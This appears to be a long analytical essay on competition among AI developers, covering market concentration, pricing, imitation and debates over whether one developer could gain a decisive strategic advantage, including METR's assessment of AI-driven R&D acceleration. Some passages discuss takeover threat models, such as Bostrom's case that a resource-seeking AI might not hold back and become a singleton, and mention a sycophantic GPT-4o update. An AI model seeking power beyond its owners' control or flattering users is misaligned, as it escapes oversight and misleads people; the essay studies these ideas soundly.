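When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was far ahead of other models, and they described a market with one clear leader. By November 2024 they were describing a more crowded market, in which sixteen developers had overtaken the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. The top four models, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, were so close that the first was expected to win only 57.7 per cent of votes against the fourth. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Prices seemed barely to cover running costs, which is close to Bertrand competition. Meta was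 giving its Llama models away, which it could afford to do because it earned its money from advertising. As a latecomer, it also had few other ways to attract attention.

They nevertheless saw a strong tendency towards concentration. Spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled every year, so a market of any given size could support fewer developers. Skilled engineers wanted to work where the most computing power was, so a newcomer had to pay extra to lure them away. Large technology companies also owned data that others could not get, such as videos and social media posts, while news sites had begun to block the programs that collect text for training.

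They compared this with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, until a shake-out left one or a few that could charge monopoly prices. Economists call this tipping. In the replicator equation, tipping occurs when fitness rises with market share. If a model's fitness is 0.8 plus 0.4 times its share, and its rival's is constant at 1.0, the model takes over the whole market if it starts with 51 per cent and dies out if it starts with 49 per cent.

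Platform markets tipped toward one or a few dominant firms because of economies of scale, network effects, feedback from user data, and users' reluctance to switch. Korinek and Vipra found that economies of scale are just as large in AI but network effects are much weaker, since someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when others join. User data helps, but it is not the main source of improvement. A lagging firm may even benefit more from extra data than the leader if the returns diminish quickly enough. They expected users' reluctance to switch to protect the leader, and left open whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

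Developers still compete on price. Nolan reports that cheaper new models and negotiated discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. But it is no longer true, at least of Anthropic, that prices barely cover running costs. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times what it spent on compute and infrastructure, according to the research firm Sacra. That spending includes more than the computing for customers, so computing for customers took at most 58 per cent of revenue.

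Inertia also protected the first mover less than Goldstein and Salib expected. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, had 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, and Anthropic was counted among the "others". In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in more than the $13 billion they give as OpenAI's expected revenue for all of 2025.

New AI developers have continued to enter the market, mostly with open-weight models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. The number of AI developers whose models had appeared there rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Only ten of the 85 had offered closed models, and that number had not changed since April, so the developers that joined later released open-weight models. These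 are running totals, so they include any developers that had since given up.

By one measure, the market in model use has become less concentrated. Du (2026) reports in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the market's Herfindahl index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. When the index is calculated from percentage shares, the effective number of competitors is 10,000 divided by the index, so that number rose from 2.2 to 4.8.

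### When developers choose how much to spend

Developers base their spending partly on the size of the market, so it may be a mistake to ask whether costs or the market will grow faster. The economist John Sutton built a theory on this link between spending and market size in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs are exogenous, which means that technology determines them. A salt producer, for example, needs a plant of a certain size and gains little from spending more. Others are endogenous, which means that firms choose them to attract customers, as they do with advertising and research.

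A larger market has room for more firms if costs are exogenous, but it may not if they are endogenous, because firms then spend more to win the larger market. Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. He found that large markets could support many firms in industries with little advertising, but that a few firms stayed dominant in heavily advertised industries, even in the largest countries.

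An example with invented numbers shows how extreme this can be. Suppose developers divide $60 billion of gross profit in proportion to their research spending raised to the power of 1.5, so that one which spends twice as much as a rival gets 2.8 times as much. Three developers will end up spending $20 billion each, which uses up all of the gross profit, and a fourth could not recover its costs at any level of spending. If the gross profit grows to $600 billion, each of the three spends $200 billion, and there is still no room for a fourth. The limit depends on how strongly customers reward the developer that is ahead, not on the size of the market. With a power of 2 the market would hold two developers, with a power of 1.25 it would hold five, and with a power of 1 or less this limit disappears.

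Some evidence suggests that developers of closed models do compete in this way. Demirer and colleagues found that these models usually keep their launch price while on sale, and that their successors often launch at about the same price. For example, Anthropic charged nearly the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Taking usage into account, prices changed in 0.9 per cent of weekly observations for closed models and 10.5 per cent for open-weight models. Closed developers mostly offer more for the same price, which requires spending on research.

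Other findings suggest that customers reward the leader less than this would require. People use models close to the frontier for programming but much weaker ones for translation and role-play. Even at the 90th percentile of use, the models in the study scored well below the best available. Many buyers evidently decide that a cheaper model is good enough, and a developer cannot win those buyers by outspending its rivals on ability.

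### The natural-monopoly dispute

If one firm can supply a market more cheaply than several could, economists call it a natural monopoly. Formally, its costs are subadditive. For any way of dividing a quantity Q into Q₁ and Q₂,

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the cost of producing that quantity. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has this property. Training is expensive and answering a query is cheap, so the average cost of a query keeps falling as a company answers more of them. More users also supply more data, which improves the product and attracts yet more users. Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have since proposed that governments regulate AI companies' prices, fund competitors or build a public alternative.

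A market with subadditive costs can still support several firms. Six developers that each spend $10 billion on similar models may duplicate $50 billion of work, but all six can stay in business if customers pay enough above running costs for each to recover its $10 billion. Costs may also stop being subadditive once the first firm runs out of capacity, as Goldstein and Salib point out. If the ping-pong factory is full, a second firm may be able to build another just as cheaply as the first firm could. Anthropic's use of expensive short-term computing is an example of an AI developer running out of capacity.

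Goldstein and Salib also argue that the fixed costs are small compared with the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the cost of serving ChatGPT's users at around $5 billion a year, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. On these figures, OpenAI had about $8 billion left after serving its users to cover a $1 billion training run. But a single training run is too narrow a measure of fixed costs. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers were losing money, and attribute the losses to research and expansion rather than to earlier investments that failed to pay off. If customers move on within months, however, research on the next model is part of the cost of keeping them. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 were $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue, although $2 billion of those expenses was a charge for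 matching employees' charitable donations.

Their reply on network effects is more convincing. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Progress depends on engineers who can devise good problems and build virtual environments for the model to practise in, and users' conversations contribute little. Too much attention to users' approval can even make a model worse, as happened with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw. The argument could weaken if models have to learn jobs that they can practise only with people. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model that learns an electrician's work by watching video and directing a person's hands, though they doubt that the volume of such data would be decisive.

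### The price of coming second

Goldstein and Salib's argument relies most heavily on imitation. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a better one, V3, for little more than $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the research that made such a cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can repeat DeepSeek's work now that it has been done. Followers can also train their models on a leader's outputs, a method called distillation.

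Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that waited six months to match today's best model would save only about 40 per cent of the computing used to train it. Most of a follower's advantage comes from the leader moving on to models that take more computing to train. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing used for frontier models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years. If both trends hold, a developer can stay six months behind the frontier with about 30 per cent of the computing the leader uses for training, and a year behind with about 9 per cent.

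In the earlier calculation, where a frontier developer needs $30 billion a year and the market has room for two, a follower one year behind might need less than $3 billion. That doesn't necessarily make room for many more developers, because imitation reduces what a follower can charge as well as what it must spend. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of similar ability and still accounted for less than 30 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter. If that price gap applied to all use, open-weight models would have received about 4 per cent of the spending.

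Most of this small sum need not reach the developers. Anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. By December 2025, OpenRouter had listed 90 companies that host models, and some of the most popular models had more than 20 hosts. Hosts don't pay for training, so hosting is Sutton's exogenous case and the market has room for many sellers. They compete on price and speed but offer identical weights, so the number of companies selling AI can rise without adding lineages.

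Cheap imitation limits how long a leader can charge high prices for any particular ability, but customers still may not pay enough to support many independent developers. Some followers can rely on income from other businesses, as Meta did when it gave Llama away. Others depend on investors who expect them to reach the frontier eventually.

Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which four leading companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep about 1 per cent of it as profit, because competition holds prices just above the cost of energy and computing. But as their own ping-pong example shows, companies whose prices only just cover running costs have little left to pay for the next model. They need either enough of a lead to make some profit before competitors catch up, or products different enough that customers will pay extra. Goldstein and Salib accept the first and think that temporary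 profits at the frontier may be what keeps innovation going. They cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that firms innovate most when they face some competition but not so much that they cannot profit from a success. For now, Goldstein and Salib think governments should leave the market alone.

### Prices and switching

Economists have begun to study how different the products are. Research by Demirer and colleagues on OpenRouter suggests that customers do not regard models as interchangeable, since successful new models did not take users from every rival. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took users from older versions of Sonnet. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 succeeded without immediate loss to other models, so they presumably brought in new uses. No model led in every kind of work, and models of similar measured ability were often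 the favourites for different tasks.

These apparent niches are not safe. The leading model on OpenRouter usually lost first place within a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models at the end of the study had together held only 20 per cent of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. A developer can keep loyal customers while replacing individual models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Turnover may be lower in the wider market, because OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy and its customers are mostly young software companies.

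Markets are also harder to tip when customers use several models at once, which economists call multihoming, because a newcomer can win some of their work without persuading them to leave another developer. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that multihoming was common among apps. Fradkin's later work with Demirer makes it look less important. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025, but most of these firms still gave over 90 per cent of their work to a single model and seem to have been trying out alternatives. The dates suggest that these figures come from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which then offered no models from Google or Anthropic, so many of these firms may have been using two OpenAI models.

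Price is a weaker reason to switch than Bertrand competition assumes. Demirer and colleagues used day-to-day price changes among hosts of the same model to estimate an elasticity just above one, which means that a host that cut its price by 10 per cent gained only slightly more than 10 per cent in use. These hosts offer identical weights but differ in speed and reliability, and changing suppliers takes effort, so a few days may be too short to see the full response. The researchers call the estimate preliminary, but if it is roughly right, a price cut brings in little extra revenue, which gives sellers less reason to start a price war.

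Even so, Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had dropped about a thousandfold by late 2025, while the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they moved to better models. Du found that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier. Flagship prices followed almost no trend, because newer flagships that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as models that do not. These figures fit a market where imitators quickly erode the profit on old abilities but developers can still charge for new ones.

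Large buyers matter more than small ones. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers accounted for 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, while some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. A company that spends at least $100,000 a year on AI can afford to test the alternatives and bargain for a discount. But it may have built its software around one developer's model, which makes switching expensive.

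### Suppliers that are also rivals

The number of independent developers also depends on who controls the resources they need. A vertically integrated company operates at several stages of production. Korinek and Vipra worried that a company that sold computing power and built models could withhold chips from competitors, or favour its own model in its office software and e-mail. Google designs its own AI chips, develops Gemini and builds it into Gmail. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models. Integration can also lower prices for customers, because two separate companies would each add a profit margin and a single company needs to add only one.

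Large companies can absorb smaller developers without formally buying them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid it $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that rising training costs drove these deals. If so, the three start-ups correspond to the firms in the fixed-cost calculation that exceed the number the market can support.

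The concern about suppliers still holds, although exclusive deals have become less typical. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to buying computing power from Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and others. Google and SpaceXAI also make models that compete with Claude. Having several suppliers is safer than having one, and a rival that earns money from Anthropic's growth has some reason to keep supplying it. Anthropic is also building up its own dedicated infrastructure. Its spending commitments came to about $895 billion by November 2026, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and it must pay even if demand is lower than expected. This is a sunk cost in Sutton's sense, and few newcomers could match it.

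Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could require companies to share data, set common technical standards so that customers can switch providers more easily, and examine partnerships as closely as mergers. They also warn that competition policy may conflict with safety. Open-weight releases help new competitors but could become too dangerous if models gain more harmful abilities. Developers in a close race may also neglect safety research.

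Korinek and Vipra raise another possibility that could outweigh all these calculations. A developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster. Its lead then keeps growing, as in the tipping example, provided that further progress does not become difficult too quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves this. Customers' tastes and the cost of training would then matter much less than who had access to the leading model. Rivals can use that model to speed up their own research as long as the developer sells it, but not if the developer keeps it for internal use. Korinek and Vipra therefore propose giving outsiders prompt access to the leading companies' most intelligent tools.

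## Strategic theory: whether one developer could leave the others behind

If the leading developer's best model helps it build the next one, its lead could eventually grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could dominate everyone else if it chose to. Writers on AI have argued about this since at least 2008. Most agree that AI could one day speed up AI research enormously, but they disagree about whether the benefit would stay with one organisation.

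### From a fast takeoff to a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom calls the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it the takeoff, and describes its speed with a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do this work, the effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of it, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next one, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

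If the takeoff lasts a week, a project with a three-month lead will finish before the runner-up starts. If it lasts ten years, several projects will be going through it at once, and the leader may never be far in front. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible in a takeoff lasting months or years. The gap between first and second place has varied widely in past technological races. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but the United States launched a satellite only four months after the Soviet Union.

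Followers can also catch up by copying the leader. Bostrom argued that this would be harder if the leader were an AI system. Companies leak secrets because their employees have their own interests and can resign or sell what they know, whereas the parts of one AI system might all work toward the same goal.

A developer with a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not set up a world government by force. Bostrom suggested that people hold back for reasons an AI might not share, such as moral scruples, dislike of risk and disagreement within their own government. An AI that always wanted more resources would have less reason to hold back, and the result would be a singleton. This step of the argument is weaker if the AI obeys its owners, who would still have the human reasons for restraint.

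Bostrom also described how a multipolar world might later turn into a singleton. After a gradual first transition to machine intelligence, a faster one could follow and leave a single power in control. Large organisations might also become less unwieldy, because 100,000 copies of an AI with shared goals might work together more easily than 100,000 employees, so the largest group could keep growing. Or rivals could merge by treaty, without a war. States often avoid ambitious treaties because they cannot be sure the other side will comply, but Bostrom thought they might solve this by jointly building an AI to enforce the terms.

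### Hanson's many small advances

The economist Robin Hanson has long disputed the idea of a runaway leader. In 2008 he began a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected one AI to improve itself until it was far more intelligent than anything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of a "fast, local increase in capability", meaning one that takes weeks or hours and happens in one place while the rest of the world carries on as before.

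Hanson mainly rejects the second half of this. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he observes that the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years, and that the rate has been fairly steady because individual innovations are tiny compared with the whole economy. He expects growth to accelerate greatly at some time in the next few centuries. After a transition of roughly a decade, the economy might double every few months. But he expects the whole economy to accelerate together, with firms selling one another the tools that make the faster growth possible.

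This fits Hanson's view of intelligence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that much of an insect's intelligence lies in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. If more advanced intelligence is similar, a developer can't get far ahead with one brilliant idea, because it needs thousands of useful parts. Buying most of them from others will be cheaper than inventing them all.

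One of Hanson's examples in the debate was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart planned to build better tools for thinking, then use them to build even better ones. His team produced remarkable things, but it did not get far ahead of the rest of the computer industry, which adopted its ideas and made most of the money.

The comparison with Engelbart is imperfect because his tools helped researchers but couldn't replace them. The history of language models partly supports both sides. One general method improved translation, programming and mathematics together, which looks more like Yudkowsky's picture of a few powerful ideas. But many rivals soon overtook the original GPT-4, the kind of diffusion Hanson expected.

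### Slow takeoff and Kokotajlo's reply

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that could be checked against economic statistics. In a slow takeoff, world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled over a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, compared with about 5 per cent for Hanson's fifteen-year doubling. "Slow" is relative to a fast takeoff, which AI Impacts describes as taking minutes to days.

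Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds a powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. The worse version would already have transformed the world, making economic growth almost as fast and armed forces almost as strong as the better version would. Whoever builds the better version would therefore face rivals nearly as powerful. Christiano still saw a roughly one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

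Gradual change can still leave little time to react. Astral Codex Ten describes a model of AI progress by the researcher Tom Davidson that has no sudden jump. But in the model, AI goes from being able to do a fifth of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in only about three years. AI well beyond human ability follows within another year.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture for the sake of argument, taking it to mean something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane would easily beat one built thirty years before. No country ever got thirty years ahead of all the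 others, but if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between 3 years and about 4 months.

Kokotajlo argued that one project could get ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, contrary to a common objection. If every project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones, the project with the most secrets has the most ideas, even if the others together discover far more. Leaks don't always come in time to help the others catch up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets leak much more easily from a whole economy than from a company.

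He estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that a takeoff of this kind would give one project a decisive advantage. In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", keeping their discoveries to themselves and living on investment or government money. This looks harder now than in 2019, because frontier developers have come to depend on customers who pay for the newest models. Such a developer couldn't keep its best models to itself for years unless somebody else paid for the next ones.

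The sketch also ends with a lead of only six months, which Kokotajlo equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. Six months at 10 to 100 times the old pace is 5 to 50 years, so he seems to assume that progress will have become faster still by then. Otherwise the lead would reach his thirty-year mark only near the top of the 5-to-50-year range.

### The arithmetic of a lead

A lead measured in months says little until one knows how much happens in a month. If the effective inputs to a model, meaning its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, grow by a factor of g every year, a developer that is L years ahead has

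g^L

times the inputs of its rival. Suppose the lead is four months, or a third of a year. At fourfold growth a year, the leader has 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times, the inputs of its rival. At a hundredfold a year, it has about 4.6 times. The same four months therefore gives a much greater advantage when progress is fast.

However, as long as both developers grow at the same constant rate, the ratio stays the same. The absolute gap keeps widening, as it does between two savings accounts that earn the same interest, but the larger account always holds 1.6 times as much as the smaller one.

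The result is different if growth reinforces itself, so that a more capable AI improves at a higher percentage rate. Suppose each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before. The follower needs 16 months for its next doubling, then 8, then 4, and the leader is on the same path four months ahead. The leader is 1.14 times as capable at the start, 1.33 times after 16 months, twice after 24 months and five times after 27. The follower ends up far less capable even though it makes no mistakes and is never more than four months behind. The formula reaches infinity soon afterwards, which no real process can do, so growth must eventually slow down and the follower can start to close the gap. Whether the leader gains a decisive advantage depends on what it can do before then.

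Davidson applied this reasoning to countries in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, a country could reinvest its output in more of them, and its growth might keep accelerating. A country that started ahead could then come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. It would have to keep the crucial technology from spreading. Other countries could also anticipate its rise, and a state with nuclear missiles might be able to threaten the leader long after the state's own economy had become insignificant.

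It is also unclear how much power a lead in inputs would give a developer. A developer with 4.6 times the effective computing of its rival might have a model that is far better at winning a war, or one that is somewhat better at programming. Nobody has measured how effective computing relates to power in anything resembling a contest between states.

### Shared progress and leaks

Kokotajlo later withdrew his main argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a developer needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

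He compares two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This represents projects that rely entirely on their own discoveries. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks greatly.

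Invented numbers can illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose the world discovers 100 useful ideas a year and the leader is 100 ideas, or one year, ahead. If discovery then becomes ten times faster, the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, of which 900 are public and 100 are its own secrets. After a year, its lead has doubled to 200 ideas. But a follower that picks up the 900 public ideas each year could gain 200 ideas in under three months.

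One reader of the review asked whether the ability to take over would depend on the lead in ideas instead, and Kokotajlo answered that it might. On that view, the leader in the example needs 3,000 secret ideas to match a thirty-year lead at the old pace, which would take 29 years if it added 100 a year. If progress were a hundred times the old pace and the leader still made 10 per cent of the discoveries itself, it would add 1,000 a year and need about three years. If it made 30 per cent of the discoveries, it would need about one year. This agrees with Kokotajlo's revised opinion that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

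Leaks limit how many secrets the leader can accumulate. If half of its secrets get out every year, a leader that adds 1,000 a year can never have more than about 2,000, but one that adds 3,000 a year would still reach the threshold. A leader can therefore make up for weaker secrecy with faster research, or for slower research with better secrecy. A leak rate that protected the balance of power in a slow decade might not protect it in a fast one. Kokotajlo expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions.

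Christiano seems to find a decisive lead more plausible for a country than for a company. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes him as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually "win a war handily". Kokotajlo answers that a company need not fight a government if it can gain control of one through lobbying and activism. But a government alert to the danger can nationalise the company first, and the state then holds the lead.

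### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best current evidence on self-reinforcing research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

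The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

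How a faster pace of work affects Anthropic's lead depends on whether and when its rivals speed up too. Suppose a company is four months ahead and doubles its pace for a year while its rivals continue as before. It makes two years' worth of progress, and its lead grows from four to sixteen months of work at the old pace. If its rivals double their pace on the same day, the lead stays at four months of work at the old pace, which they can now do in two months. If they double their pace four months later, they remain four months behind, but that gap now represents eight months of work at the old pace.

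METR examined only one company, so it could not tell which of these is happening. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the difference. The scores may have understated the ability of Anthropic's older models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. The difference could also mean that Anthropic really sped up more than its competitors, which is what matters for a lead, but the combined figure can't establish that.

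Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". So a frontier developer believes that it has useful knowledge its rivals lack, and is trying to keep it from them. But the rivals may have made the same discoveries and kept them secret too.

Developers also keep some models secret. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at the model called Mythos, and otherwise no change in the pace of progress. The unreleased models made that interpretation hard to defend. Someone who compares only the products on sale may therefore misjudge how far apart the developers are.

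### Chips and experiments

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, efficiency has to grow 2 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace.

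Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, and uses a standard economic formula in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times experiments. If computing power stays the same, making discovery 2 to 3 times faster then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Researchers have also used up the easiest ideas sooner, so the labour multiple needed today may be about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, though people are not very good at judging how much faster a tool has made them.

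By the same formula, a leader with ten times its rival's research labour, but no more chips, would improve its algorithms only about 3.2 times as fast. The rival could match that pace if it had ten times the leader's computing power. An advantage in AI researchers therefore produces a less than proportional lead, and others can still compete through chips, data centres and electricity. Extra labour could help even less than this formula implies. If experiments took up half of all research time and nothing could replace them, infinitely fast labour would at most double the output.

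The difficulty of finding new ideas also tends to favour followers, because the leader reaches the hard problems first while followers work on problems that have already been solved. But if more capable models raise research productivity faster than ideas become harder to find, progress keeps accelerating. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation would then reach superintelligence within a year. METR's public evidence covers about a year of faster progress, which is too short to distinguish a higher constant rate from a rate that keeps rising.

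### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

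Kaplan was replying to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, show that this loss can be a poor measure of capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 against 149.

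A developer can therefore gain ground through methods that a rival wouldn't notice by counting chips or watching for larger training runs. But an engineer who changes jobs can carry a training recipe in her head, so a lead that consists mostly of algorithms is likely to be easier to lose than a lead in hardware. Kaplan's figures don't show how many of these methods were secret, or how soon competitors found them independently. They also can't cleanly separate the effect of ideas from the effect of computing power, because researchers use computing power to find the ideas.

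### What a six-week delay costs

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay that the company had delayed pre-training its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to one from September that had called for a slowdown. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

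Anthropic continued its research during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded. The arithmetic would support Amodei if all progress had stopped for six weeks. Anthropic's inputs would then be lower by a factor of 1.17 if they were growing fourfold a year, or 1.7 if they were growing a hundredfold.

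The same group expects more from a different measure. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and has committed Anthropic to 14 days as an experiment. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout the takeoff, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The waits add up because developers start using each model later to build the next. The total delay is no longer than this because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, during each wait.

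These estimates suggest that a leader can postpone a large training run, or have one fail, without losing much of its technical lead. Rivals may gain more in the market, since customers will get the new model six weeks later regardless of research progress. All the estimates come from one model of how AI research will speed up, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and the uncertainty around the medians is wide. The estimates also measure when a capability arrives, not how far ahead the leader will be at the time.

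A leader can also speed up its competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and says that Anthropic has at times given up large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He thinks leading is still worthwhile because other companies copy the leader's safety practices as well as its products.

### Merging the leading projects

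Some people have proposed ending the race among Western developers by combining them into a single project, usually under the American government and often modeled on the Manhattan Project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the idea for Forethought in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

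A merged project would remove the pressure on Western companies to beat one another by cutting corners. It could also pool their chips, so three equal developers could do a training run three times as large as any of them could alone. That equals about nine and a half months of progress at fourfold growth a year, or about three months at hundredfold growth. The gain happens only once, and the project might lose some of it through bureaucracy or the absence of competitors. It could use the extra lead for safety work if China did not respond by speeding up. Hadshar and Davidson thought China might, because a single national project looks more threatening than several companies.

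The effect on security is also unclear. A government could help a single project guard its secrets better than private companies do, but a spy would then need to get into only one place to find everything.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that merging AI developers into a single project would do more harm than good. Their main worry was that it would concentrate power. When there are several developers, a government or customer that distrusts one can turn to another, and each company has a reason to expose the others' misconduct. Whoever ran the only project would control the most capable AI in the world with few such checks. Anyone who fears that careless competitors will lose control of their AI may reasonably weigh this differently, since a merger would reduce the number of competitors.

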